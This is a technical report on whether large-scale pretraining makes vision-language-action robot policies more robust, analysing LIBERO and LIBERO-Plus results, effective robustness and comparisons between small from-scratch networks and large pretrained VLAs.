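# Whether large-scale pretraining makes vision-language-action policies more robust to perturbations

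## Robot policies and the tests that perturb them

A robot policy is a program that takes in a robot's sensor readings and returns its next movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It is built around a vision-language model (VLM), a network already trained on web-scale images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers also train many VLAs on large, mixed collections of robot demonstrations before training them for a particular task. They hope this pretraining will keep the robot working when someone moves the camera, dims the lights or rewords the instruction. Perturbation tests make changes like these to measure whether it does.

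### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's command at every moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for those readings comes close to the recorded command. In the notation of *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), training chooses the parameters θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ) over the demonstrations, where o_t is the readings at time t, ℓ is the instruction and a_{t:t+H} is the commands over the next H steps. This objective does not reward finishing the task, and the network gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes unless the demonstrators happened to record some recoveries. A small error can leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covers, where the network's next output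 is less reliable, so errors compound.

The block of H commands is called an action chunk. The original OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, produced one action at a time, as seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper), and needed about a third of a second for each action. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed it to output eight steps in a single pass. That change alone raised its success on the LIBERO benchmark, described below, from 76.5% to 90.2%. Longer chunks are not always better, however. For a much smaller policy with 16-step chunks, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, found that halving the chunk length lowered success by about three points and doubling it lowered success by about two. OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' version of OpenVLA, executes all eight steps before it takes a new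 picture, whereas MINERVA makes a new prediction at every step and averages the overlapping predictions.

A typical policy receives images from cameras, usually a fixed third-person camera that sees the whole table and a wrist camera on the robot's hand. An image encoder turns each image into a list of feature vectors (256 per image in OpenVLA-OFT). The policy also receives the instruction as text and the joint readings (the angles of the arm and the state of the gripper) as one more vector. In a VLA, the pretrained part, called the backbone, combines images and text into internal features, and an action head turns those features into motor commands.

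Action heads come in two common designs. OpenVLA-OFT uses a small network that outputs the whole chunk at once and is trained to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the demonstrated commands. Physical Intelligence's π models use a larger "action expert" that starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk over ten small steps, a method called flow matching. According to *Pri4R* (2026), the action expert can read the backbone's image and text features, but the backbone cannot read the action expert's features, a restriction meant to protect what the backbone learned in pretraining.

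### Three stages of training

A VLA can go through three training stages: web pretraining on internet images and text, robot-data pretraining on large mixed collections of demonstrations, and fine-tuning on demonstrations of the test tasks.

OpenVLA-OFT shows the training stages most clearly. Its backbone is Prismatic, a VLM that joins two pretrained image encoders to the language model Llama 2. OpenVLA's developers trained all of this VLM's weights, including the image encoders, on about a million episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset from many different robots. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the result on roughly 500 LIBERO demonstrations at a time, using LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. OpenVLA's robot-data pretraining used a single third-person camera and no joint readings, so OpenVLA-OFT learned to use its wrist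 camera from the fine-tuning demonstrations, on top of general-purpose image features.

In π0.5, web pretraining and robot-data pretraining overlap. Black and colleagues started from a web-trained VLM and trained it for 280,000 steps on a mixture of about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in some 100 homes, data from other robots in homes and laboratories, and more web data (captions, questions about pictures, and object locations). They then trained it for another 80,000 steps to specialise it for household work, adding the action expert with randomly initialised weights. Web images stayed in the mixture during both stages. They tested the model on real robots in kitchens and bedrooms. LIBERO comparisons use a further fine-tuned copy of π0.5, distributed with the open-source library LeRobot.

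MINERVA, at the other extreme, is a family of small networks trained on the test tasks alone, with all weights, including the image encoder's, starting out random. Its smallest successful version has 0.54 million parameters, against roughly 4 billion for π0.5. The networks take no language input and instead identify the task from a table with one entry for each of the 40 tasks. Sendai and colleagues trained models in this family on 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations in about two hours on one GPU, using a larger network as a teacher for the smaller ones.

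Policies described as trained "from scratch" can still contain pretrained parts. Kim and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed robot included two smaller policies with that label, ACT and Diffusion Policy. On the tasks that depended on the instruction, ACT took its language features from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, and Diffusion Policy took its features from DistilBERT, a pretrained text model. Even a policy that starts with entirely random weights is hard to compare with a VLA, because the two also differ in size, architecture and often inputs. A copy of the same VLA trained without one stage isolates the effect of that stage far better, but such copies are expensive to make and therefore rare.

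### LIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm at a table, in a kitchen or in a similar scene. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tasks to study lifelong learning rather than robustness. In lifelong learning, a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier data. There are 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. A task counts as solved when the simulator confirms a set of logical conditions, such as that the bowl is on the plate.

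VLA researchers dropped the sequential part and kept four suites of ten tasks:

- **Spatial:** put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are on the table, and the instruction picks one out by its location.
- **Object:** pick up a named item and place it. The item differs from task to task.
- **Goal:** the same objects in the same layout every time, with a different goal for each task.
- **Long:** tasks with several steps in a row.

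The usual test runs 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in all, in the same scenes as the fine-tuning data. We call success under these conditions "clean success".

LIBERO tests policies in almost the same scenes they were trained on. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each test task has the same instruction, visual surroundings, objects and goal as its training counterpart. Only the initial placement of the objects differs, by shifts too small to notice by eye. A policy can therefore score very well by interpolating between training demonstrations.

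In 2026, researchers measured what the LIBERO benchmark demands of a policy. MINERVA's 0.54-million-parameter network reached 95.1%. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested a program that requires no policy training. It stores the demonstrations, finds the stored moments most similar to the current one, and executes a weighted average of the actions that followed them. The program solved 91.7% of episodes, but it still relied on pretraining, because it compared images using a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. With raw pixels, it solved 57.2%. In the same study, π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO scored 97.7%.

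A lookup table scores only six points below a leading VLA, and the differences among the top policies are mostly noise. Sendai and colleagues retrained one network of about a million parameters from three random seeds and got averages between 94.6% and 96.75%. At a success rate of 97%, chance in 2,000 episodes adds about three quarters of a point either way. They reasonably concluded that reported gains above roughly 97% are unlikely to reflect the abilities that motivate large models. Two policies with nearly equal clean success can still differ widely under perturbation. In tests by Grachev and colleagues, π0.5 and another VLA, VLA-JEPA, were half a point apart on LIBERO and more than eleven points apart once the scenes changed.

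Clean success is still somewhat informative at lower scores, especially on the Long suite, where a policy that cannot chain several steps will do worse. When shrunk to 0.24 million parameters, MINERVA still scored 95.2% on Spatial but fell to 73.0% on Long. The lookup program also had its lowest score on Long, 81.4% compared with 96.2% for π0.5.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests policies outside their training scenes by altering the 40 tasks along seven perturbation axes, each one kind of change made at test time. The benchmark has 10,030 altered versions, or variants.

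| Axis | Variants | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,599 | The third-person camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, shifts around the scene on a sphere (within cones of 15° to 75°), or turns in place by 2° to 10° |
| Robot starting state | 1,550 | The arm begins with its joints in different positions |
| Language | 1,537 | A language model rewrites the instruction |
| Light | 1,142 | The colour or direction of the light changes, highlights become stronger or weaker, shadows go on or off |
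| Background | 1,076 | Walls, table or floor get new textures, such as brick in place of paint |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | The images suffer motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass |
| Object layout | 1,525 | Unfamiliar objects appear in the scene, or the target object sits somewhere else or at another angle |

Some of these labels are imprecise. The "camera" perturbation moves only the third-person camera, so policies that also use a wrist camera keep an undisturbed view. "Sensor noise" is mostly blur. The language rewrites range from mild to bizarre. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" only adds a remark about turning on the burner afterwards, while another calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food."

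The layout axis places two different demands on a policy, which should ignore an extra object on the table but must respond when the target has moved. The robot axis also requires a changed movement, because the arm has a different path to travel. On the light and background axes, the old movement would still work, provided the policy can recognise the scene. Grachev and colleagues argue that LIBERO-Plus largely preserves the tasks and their solutions, so it mostly measures tolerance for altered observations and instructions and provides little evidence about situations that require new trajectories.

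How Fei and colleagues selected the variants affects how to read the scores. They generated 14,000 candidates, 500 for each combination of suite and axis, ran several well-known VLAs on them, and discarded tasks that all or a large majority of these models solved. Light and background lost the most, over 40% of their candidates each, partly because a further step balanced the subtypes. The remaining variants are harder than a random sample of the candidates would be. The filter probably also puts the VLAs of that time at a slight disadvantage against other kinds of policy, because it removed variants those VLAs found easy without doing the same for the other policies. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

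The sizes of changes on different axes can't be compared, since no common scale measures both a ten-degree camera rotation and a switch to a brick wall. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of VLAs and related policies, cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, and the safest comparisons are between policies on the same axis.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which a policy trains on standard LIBERO data and is then tested on LIBERO-Plus without further adaptation. In *RoboSeed*, one checkpoint of a policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Each variant is run for one episode, compared with 50 per task on LIBERO. For an axis with 1,600 variants, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and somewhat more in practice because the variants all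 derive from the same 40 tasks. Some studies use smaller samples. Grachev and colleagues ran 60 variants per axis, which is enough for an overall ranking but too few to detect small differences on any one axis.

A second protocol fine-tunes policies on altered scenes before testing them. Fei and colleagues also released training data for this, which they made by replaying the original LIBERO actions under new cameras, lights, textures and so on and keeping the successful runs. They reported over 20,000 trajectories, while *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives 14,347 episodes. Fine-tuning on this data raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera axis. Mixing results from the two protocols would undermine conclusions about pretraining, because this gain comes from the fine-tuning data, and the score of a policy already trained with moved cameras doesn't show what its pretraining contributed.

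*LIBERO-Plus* reports two sets of per-axis results for the same models. One comes from an analysis of single perturbations that preceded the final benchmark, and the other covers the benchmark's official categories. On the camera axis, OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% in the first set and 56.4% in the second. The supplement breaks the scores down by suite, and weighting those by the number of variants reproduces the 56.4%. The gap is wider on the robot axis (37.2% against 31.9%) and reversed on the light axis (85.8% against 88.7%). Papers that cite *LIBERO-Plus* may use either set. From here on, this report quotes the official category totals unless the text notes otherwise.

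## Invariance, and how to tell it from a better fit to the training scenes

If a pretrained policy scores higher than a small one after the lighting changes, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is invariance or a better fit to the training scenes. Pretraining may have made the policy's commands depend less on the light, which is invariance. Or it may only have made the policy better at the task in its training scenes, so that it starts from a higher level and still scores higher after the change. In that case, the new lighting hurts it as much as it would hurt any other policy of equal skill.

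### What invariance requires

Let s stand for everything in the scene that bears on how the arm should move, such as the position of the bowl, and let n stand for a nuisance variable, such as the colour of the light. Together they determine the readings o(s, n). A policy π is invariant to n if

π(a | o(s, n), ℓ) = π(a | o(s, n′), ℓ)

for every s, every instruction ℓ and every pair of values n and n′. Both sides are probability distributions over actions, because a flow-matching policy can return slightly different commands for the same picture. No trained network satisfies the equation exactly, so in practice invariance is a matter of degree.

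The equation alone is a poor standard. A policy that ignored its cameras and replayed one recorded motion would satisfy it for any nuisance variable, but would miss the bowl if the bowl moved a few centimetres. A milder version of this problem occurs on the language axis of LIBERO-Plus. MINERVA receives a task number instead of words, so rewording cannot affect it, and its 0.99-million-parameter version solved 96.7% of the reworded variants that Sendai and colleagues sampled. Rewording also cannot affect a VLA that ignores its instruction.

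Invariance therefore also requires that when s or ℓ changes in a way that calls for a different motion, the actions change to match. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers both react to changes that are irrelevant to the task and miss changes that are relevant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally defines these two errors and describes a tradeoff between them.

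In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) turned both conditions into tests for VLAs. They took 1,864 simulated runs that five VLAs had completed successfully, made five altered versions of each, and measured how far the path of the robot's hand moved. If the change is a synonym, a different brightness or an extra object far from the target, the new path should stay within a tolerance of the old one. If the target moves, the path should shift roughly in proportion. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, they counted 6,286 failures, 1,991 of them in runs that passed the simulator's own success check. Extra objects caused the most violations in most comparisons. The totals are limited evidence of how often the VLAs fail, because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at percentiles of the distances they observed, which partly fixes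 the number of violations.

When the camera moves, the image encoder should be equivariant, meaning that its output changes in a matching, predictable way, while the policy as a whole should be invariant. The bowl appears somewhere else in the picture, so features that encode its position there have to change, but the correct motion of the arm across the table stays the same. Some part of the network therefore has to infer where the camera is relative to the robot and correct for the shift. This is harder than handling a brick wall, where discarding the texture is enough. Discarding position would be harmless for naming objects, but it would remove information needed to move the arm.

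Benchmarks sometimes change more than n. According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the official LIBERO-Plus instructions on the six non-language axes have a leftover tag, such as "table 1", after the ordinary wording. A VLA that receives these instructions verbatim has to handle slightly odd text as well as the new light or camera, unlike a policy that identifies tasks by number.

A success rate doesn't measure invariance directly either. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) compared successful LIBERO-Plus runs with successful runs of the same tasks in clean scenes. Under camera perturbations in the Spatial suite, π0.5 and another VLA, VLANeXt, succeeded about equally often, at 69.7% and 68.0%. But π0.5's successful runs took 22.5% longer than in the clean scenes (the median across tasks) and involved 37.8% more opening and closing of the gripper. For VLANeXt, the increases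 were 4.2% and 2.5%. In one run π0.5 dropped the bowl and picked it up again, and the run still counted as a success. New lighting barely changed π0.5's success rate on that suite (98.8% to 98.6%), but its successful runs took about 5% longer. Most studies report only success, so they test whether the outcome is invariant, which is a much weaker condition than the equation above.

### Three ways to score a loss

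Studies report success under perturbation as it stands, as a drop in points from clean success, or as retention, which is perturbed success divided by clean success. Here are two invented policies:

| | Clean success | Perturbed success | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 74% |
| Policy B | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 70% |

Policy A has higher perturbed success and retention, but Policy B has the smaller drop. If Policy B had succeeded 48% of the time in the altered scenes instead of 42%, its retention would be 80%, higher than Policy A's, even though it would still fail more often than Policy A in those scenes.

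The drop in success rate makes weak policies look more robust than they are, since a policy that starts at 10% can lose at most ten points. Retention, the share of the original success rate that remains under perturbation, corrects for this. But a policy that replays one motion and happens to solve one task in ten, with or without the perturbation, still has 100% retention. Both measures are also hard to interpret when the perturbation is very mild or very harsh. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested four VLAs on the Spatial suite at four levels of image corruption. The mildest level raised OpenVLA's success rate from 76.2% to 83.7%, a retention of 110%. At the harshest level, every policy fell below 1.4%, too low for any measure to rank them.

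Someone choosing a robot should mostly care about perturbed success. But to find out what pretraining contributes, we need to know what perturbed success to expect from a policy given its clean success, and none of the three measures includes this expected value.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, supplied the missing quantity. They fitted a curve β that gives the usual accuracy on a shifted test set for each level of accuracy on the standard one, using ordinary models without any special robustness treatment. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the curve:

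ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. They fitted β as a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 100%.

For robot policies, acc₁ is clean success, acc₂ is perturbed success, and the line is fitted to policies trained from scratch. Suppose one such policy has 80% clean and 30% perturbed success, and another has 95% and 50%. The log-odds line through these two points predicts 57% perturbed success at 97% clean success. A pretrained policy with 97% clean and 57% perturbed success beats the better from-scratch policy by seven points under perturbation, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line. If it reached 75% under perturbation, its effective robustness would be 18 points. Small differences in clean success matter near the top because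 going from 95% to 97% removes two fifths of the failures.

Pretraining can still be useful if its effective robustness is zero, because it may raise accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the intervention, and argued that a useful method should improve both. Training classifiers against adversarial images, for example, gave them high effective robustness on a test of consistency across video frames but lowered their shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average.

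The line is hard to fit for robots. Sendai and colleagues' networks with 0.54, 0.99 and 4.89 million parameters scored 95.05%, 96.75% and 97.15% on LIBERO, and 46.7%, 46.0% and 55.7% on a LIBERO-Plus sample. Their clean success rates differ by at most 2.1 percentage points, and three retrainings of the middle network varied by at least that much, so any slope fitted to these results would be mostly noise.

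The choice of clean test also affects which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. Each group looked more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training source. The problem is probably smaller for robots, because the policies in these comparisons all train on LIBERO at some stage.

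### What each reading predicts at equal clean success

When two policies have the same clean success, β is the same for both, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their perturbed success and can be computed without fitting a line.

If pretraining only gives a better fit to the training scenes, that difference should be zero on every axis, apart from chance. If it gives invariance, the pretrained policy should be ahead where the old motion would still work, as with new lights, new walls or reworded instructions. Its path should change little in those cases, but it should still follow the target when the target moves. An advantage on the robot axis, where the policy needs a new path, would require another explanation, such as wider experience of arm positions during robot-data pretraining.

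Matching two policies on clean success controls less well for fit to the training scenes when both are near 97%. One policy may grasp the bowl squarely while the other barely catches the rim, and the simulator counts both as successes. A perturbation could then make only the second policy fail, and the first would appear invariant when it only fits the training scenes better. Matching the policies at lower clean success, for instance by training both on fewer demonstrations, would be a better test.

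A policy with higher clean success can do worse under perturbation. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on top of a video generator and another on top of an image-editing model. The video-based policy scored 98.15% on LIBERO and 64.54% on a LIBERO-Plus subset, while the image-editing-based policy scored 96.75% and 79.95%. No single curve that rises with clean success can pass through both points. But the policies differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the 15-point gap on LIBERO-Plus can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

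### The precedent from image classification

Vision researchers had the same argument a few years earlier, with far more models to compare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, against accuracy on the original, the 78 ordinary models fell almost exactly on one line. Better architectures raised accuracy on both test sets but rarely moved a model off the line. Only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness across several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. One network trained on 300 million images landed slightly below the line.

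CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, was an exception to this pattern. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, found that CLIP models used without any ImageNet training reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. Captions were the most obvious new element, so learning from language seemed a natural explanation for the improvement.

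Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested that idea by holding the images fixed. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one set of models on the text, as CLIP does, and another on ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, far below the original CLIP. They also ran the reverse test on 15 million YFCC images, where CLIP training does give effective robustness. A network trained first on the images alone, then on labels from simple word matches in the captions, reached 35.7% on ImageNet against 37.9% for CLIP, with similar effective robustness. They concluded that the diversity of the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness gains, and that captions helped mainly by making it easy to assemble such a varied collection.

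Later work mostly supports that conclusion. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a slight but consistent advantage for CLIP over classifiers trained on the same images, possibly because captions carry more detail than labels. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) varied the images in CLIP's training set and found that its effective robustness on sketches and other stylised pictures changed with them, while its effective robustness on natural photos barely changed.

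A model can sit well above the line because its training data already covered the "shifted" cases, without having learned to disregard style in general. The CLIP paper makes this point, reporting that CLIP got only 88% on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, and that a simple classifier on raw pixels did better. Similarly, a robot policy might tolerate a moved camera because its pretraining included many camera positions. It would behave like an invariant policy within that range, but its advantage could disappear outside it. Separating coverage from invariance requires knowing what was in the pretraining data or testing well beyond it.

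The precedent comes with two warnings for robots, one of which concerns fine-tuning. When CLIP's developers fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked other pretrained networks through fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, vanishing on ImageNetV2 by the end, though some remained on two other test sets. Networks trained from random weights never showed a significant amount. The fine-tuned CLIP models in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fared better, losing some robustness but keeping a significant part. VLAs in LIBERO comparisons have usually been fine-tuned until they solve nearly every clean episode,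 and by that stage the classifiers had lost most of their advantage.

The other warning is that CLIP's gains came on unmodified photographs from new sources. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models under other shifts. The shifts in LIBERO-Plus are all artificial, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2.

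### How large a difference must be

If a policy succeeds with probability p on each of n independent rollouts, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 rollouts at a success rate of 70 to 75%, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such policies is about 2 points, so the difference has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This is roughly the threshold for a single axis of the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark. For the smaller samples of Grachev and colleagues, it is about 16 points. Comparing the policies variant by variant can lower the threshold, because both face the same scenes, but this requires the individual outcomes, not just the totals.

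That calculation covers only chance variation in the test episodes. Retraining a policy with another random seed produces a different policy, and running more rollouts doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. Sendai and colleagues' three retrainings had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on LIBERO. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports 1.5 points on LIBERO and 3.9 on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. Yu and colleagues found only about 0.4 points on their LIBERO-Plus subset, although three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

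Training occasionally fails on one seed. *NS-VLA* (2026) trained VLA-Adapter on five demonstrations per task, and its three seeds scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5% on the Long suite. The main LIBERO-Plus comparison used the failed seed, which solved none of the 300 Long variants it was tested on. Another seed solved 31.2% of the full set of Long variants, against 47.1% for the competing policy, a gap of about 16 points. On the other three suites the two policies were nearly tied, with 545 and 542 successes out of 900. A gap of four or five points between single training runs is therefore weak evidence about pretraining, even when it is measured over thousands of rollouts. A much larger gap should be checked with a second seed if either policy has failed on a whole suite.

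## Small policies trained from scratch compared with large pretrained ones

MINERVA is a good comparison for the VLAs because it has no pretrained parts and its success rate without perturbations is nearly the same as theirs. Under perturbation, some of the differences are far too large to be due to chance or an unlucky training seed. In new lighting, π0.5 outperforms MINERVA by about 90 percentage points. When the arm starts in an unfamiliar position, MINERVA's smallest successful network outperforms OpenVLA-OFT by 25 percentage points, although OpenVLA-OFT has about 14,000 times as many parameters.

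### How MINERVA works

A single small convolutional network processes the images from the third-person and wrist cameras. It works at low resolution, since training shrinks each image to 144 pixels a side and randomly crops it to 128. For each of 48 or more learned patterns, the network computes the average position at which the pattern appears. These positions, called keypoints, are the only visual information the rest of the policy receives. The task number adjusts the network's filters, so the same image can yield different keypoints for different tasks. An action head combines the keypoints with the joint readings and the task number, and produces commands by flow matching, as the π models do.

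Sendai and colleagues kept shrinking this design to find how small it could be before performance dropped sharply. Clean success fell only from 97.45% with 9.66 million parameters to 95.05% with 0.54 million, then to 88.6% with 0.24 million and 68.3% with 0.09 million. Parameters were more useful in the image encoder than in the action head. Cutting the encoder from 0.49 to 0.13 million parameters while keeping the total the same lowered success by 1.4 points on average over three seeds. The recipe also reached 94.6% success on a larger set of 89 LIBERO tasks.

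The advantage of such a network is speed. On a laptop's processor, the 0.54-million-parameter version computes a chunk of actions in 9 milliseconds, while π0.5 takes nearly 13 seconds.

### Results on LIBERO-Plus

Sendai and colleagues tested three of their networks on a sample of LIBERO-Plus variants, with two episodes per variant. Their rounded percentages are consistent with a sample of 404 variants, with 43 to 65 per axis. Per-axis scores in the middle of the range could therefore be off by roughly 8 to 12 points in either direction by chance, depending on how often the two episodes of a variant have the same outcome.

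The VLA scores below come from two sources. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA, a 7.5-billion-parameter VLA that first learns a vocabulary of abstract actions from video. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added π0.5 and retested π0. *ΔWAM* (2026) repeats both newer results as baselines. Each cell gives success in percent, with retention in brackets.

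| | MINERVA 0.54M | MINERVA 4.89M | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0, first test | π0, rerun | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05 | 97.15 | 97.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 96.9 |
| Light | 1.1 (1) | 6.5 (7) | 88.7 (91) | 69.0 (72) | 85.0 (90) | 89.3 (98) | 96.9 (100) |
| Background | 9.3 (10) | 7.0 (7) | 93.3 (96) | 81.0 (85) | 81.4 (86) | 84.1 (92) | 94.6 (98) |
| Camera | 11.5 (12) | 34.6 (36) | 56.4 (58) | 1.8 (2) | 13.8 (15) | 61.0 (67) | 75.4 (78) |
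| Robot starting state | 57.1 (60) | 63.5 (65) | 31.9 (33) | 46.2 (49) | 6.0 (6) | 40.8 (45) | 77.5 (80) |
| Sensor noise | 68.5 (72) | 73.8 (76) | 75.8 (78) | 21.2 (22) | 79.0 (84) | 80.1 (88) | 89.7 (93) |
| Object layout | 60.7 (64) | 78.7 (81) | 74.2 (76) | 31.9 (34) | 68.9 (73) | 76.4 (84) | 85.7 (88) |
| Language | 96.7 (102) | 99.2 (102) | 79.5 (82) | 69.6 (73) | 58.8 (62) | 63.5 (70) | 85.6 (88) |
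| All axes except language | 37.8 (40) | 48.0 (49) | 67.8 (70) | 38.1 (40) | 52.7 (56) | 70.5 (77) | 85.7 (88) |

MINERVA's figure in the layout row is an average of two results that Sendai and colleagues list separately, weighted by sample sizes inferred from their percentages. The larger network solved 95.5% of the variants with unfamiliar objects and 58.9% of the other layout variants.

MINERVA does worse than every VLA in the table when the light or background changes. The larger network's 6.5% success rate on light is about six successes in 92 episodes, and none of the three network sizes reached 10% on either axis. Yet the same network does about as well as OpenVLA-OFT under blur, and extra objects barely affect it. The low resolution may be part of the reason. At 128 pixels a side, moderate blur removes little detail that the network could have used, while a new light or a brick wall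 changes colours across much of the picture.

When the starting state is perturbed, both MINERVA networks beat OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0. Fei and colleagues' choice of variants can't reverse this for OpenVLA-OFT. They dropped 450 of the 2,000 starting-state candidates, many of them because most VLAs solved them. If OpenVLA-OFT had solved all 450, it would still score 47% on the full set, and MINERVA would probably have gained from the easier variants too. π0.5 beats both MINERVA networks, the larger one by 14 points.

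The two tests of π0 gave very different results. With a moved camera, π0 succeeded 13.8% of the time in the first test and 61.0% in the rerun. With a changed starting state, it succeeded 6.0% and 40.8% of the time. The π models exist in two software libraries, and Zhang and colleagues, who used the JAX version, mention a known performance gap between the two. It is unclear whether that explains the discrepancy. Clean success was only three points higher in the first test, so checking it would not have revealed a problem. MINERVA's larger network handles a moved camera better than π0 did in the first test, but 26 points worse than π0 did in the rerun. With a changed starting state, it beats both π0 results.

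### What equal clean success implies

MINERVA's 4.89-million-parameter network and OpenVLA-OFT have practically identical success rates without perturbations, so the difference between their success rates under perturbation is also the difference in their effective robustness. OpenVLA-OFT is ahead by 82 points when the lighting is changed, 86 when the background is changed and 22 when the camera is changed. MINERVA is ahead by 32 points when the starting state is changed. The two are within sampling error of each other on sensor noise and layout.

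If OpenVLA-OFT had only fit the training scenes better, all these differences would have been near zero. It may also grasp objects more firmly, which might not show when policies succeed equally often in unperturbed scenes, but firmer grasps are a poor explanation for gaps of over 80 points. They should also have helped under blur and with displaced objects, where OpenVLA-OFT has no detectable advantage. The results look much more like tolerance for particular changes in appearance.

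The advantages of large pretrained policies seem limited to certain perturbations. A VLA can have 97% clean success and a very large advantage under new lighting, yet do much worse than a tiny network when its arm starts in a different position. UniVLA is the extreme case. Excluding the language axis, it scores 38.1% overall, against 37.8% for MINERVA's 0.54-million-parameter network. UniVLA does better on light and background but worse on camera, noise and layout, and averaging over the axes hides these differences.

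π0.5 is the only VLA in the table that beats MINERVA on all six axes where the comparison is fair. Its margin over the larger network is 16 points on sensor noise and only 7 on layout, which could be chance.

These results don't show that pretraining is the cause, because the VLAs are also far larger than MINERVA, have different architectures, and were fine-tuned differently. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the lighting result, since going from 0.54 to 4.89 million parameters raised success there by only five points. But the larger of those two networks is still about a thousand times smaller than a VLA, and it also has self-attention in its action head, which the smaller one lacks.

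### Pretrained VLAs with other profiles

Scores for a wider set of VLAs show how much pretrained policies differ from one another. Those for OpenVLA, WorldVLA, NORA, π0-FAST and the two OpenVLA-OFT variants come from Fei and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| | Clean | Light | Background | Camera | Starting state | Noise | Layout | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
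| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 10.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 81.0 |
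| HoloBrain0-GD | 96.7 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 66.9 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
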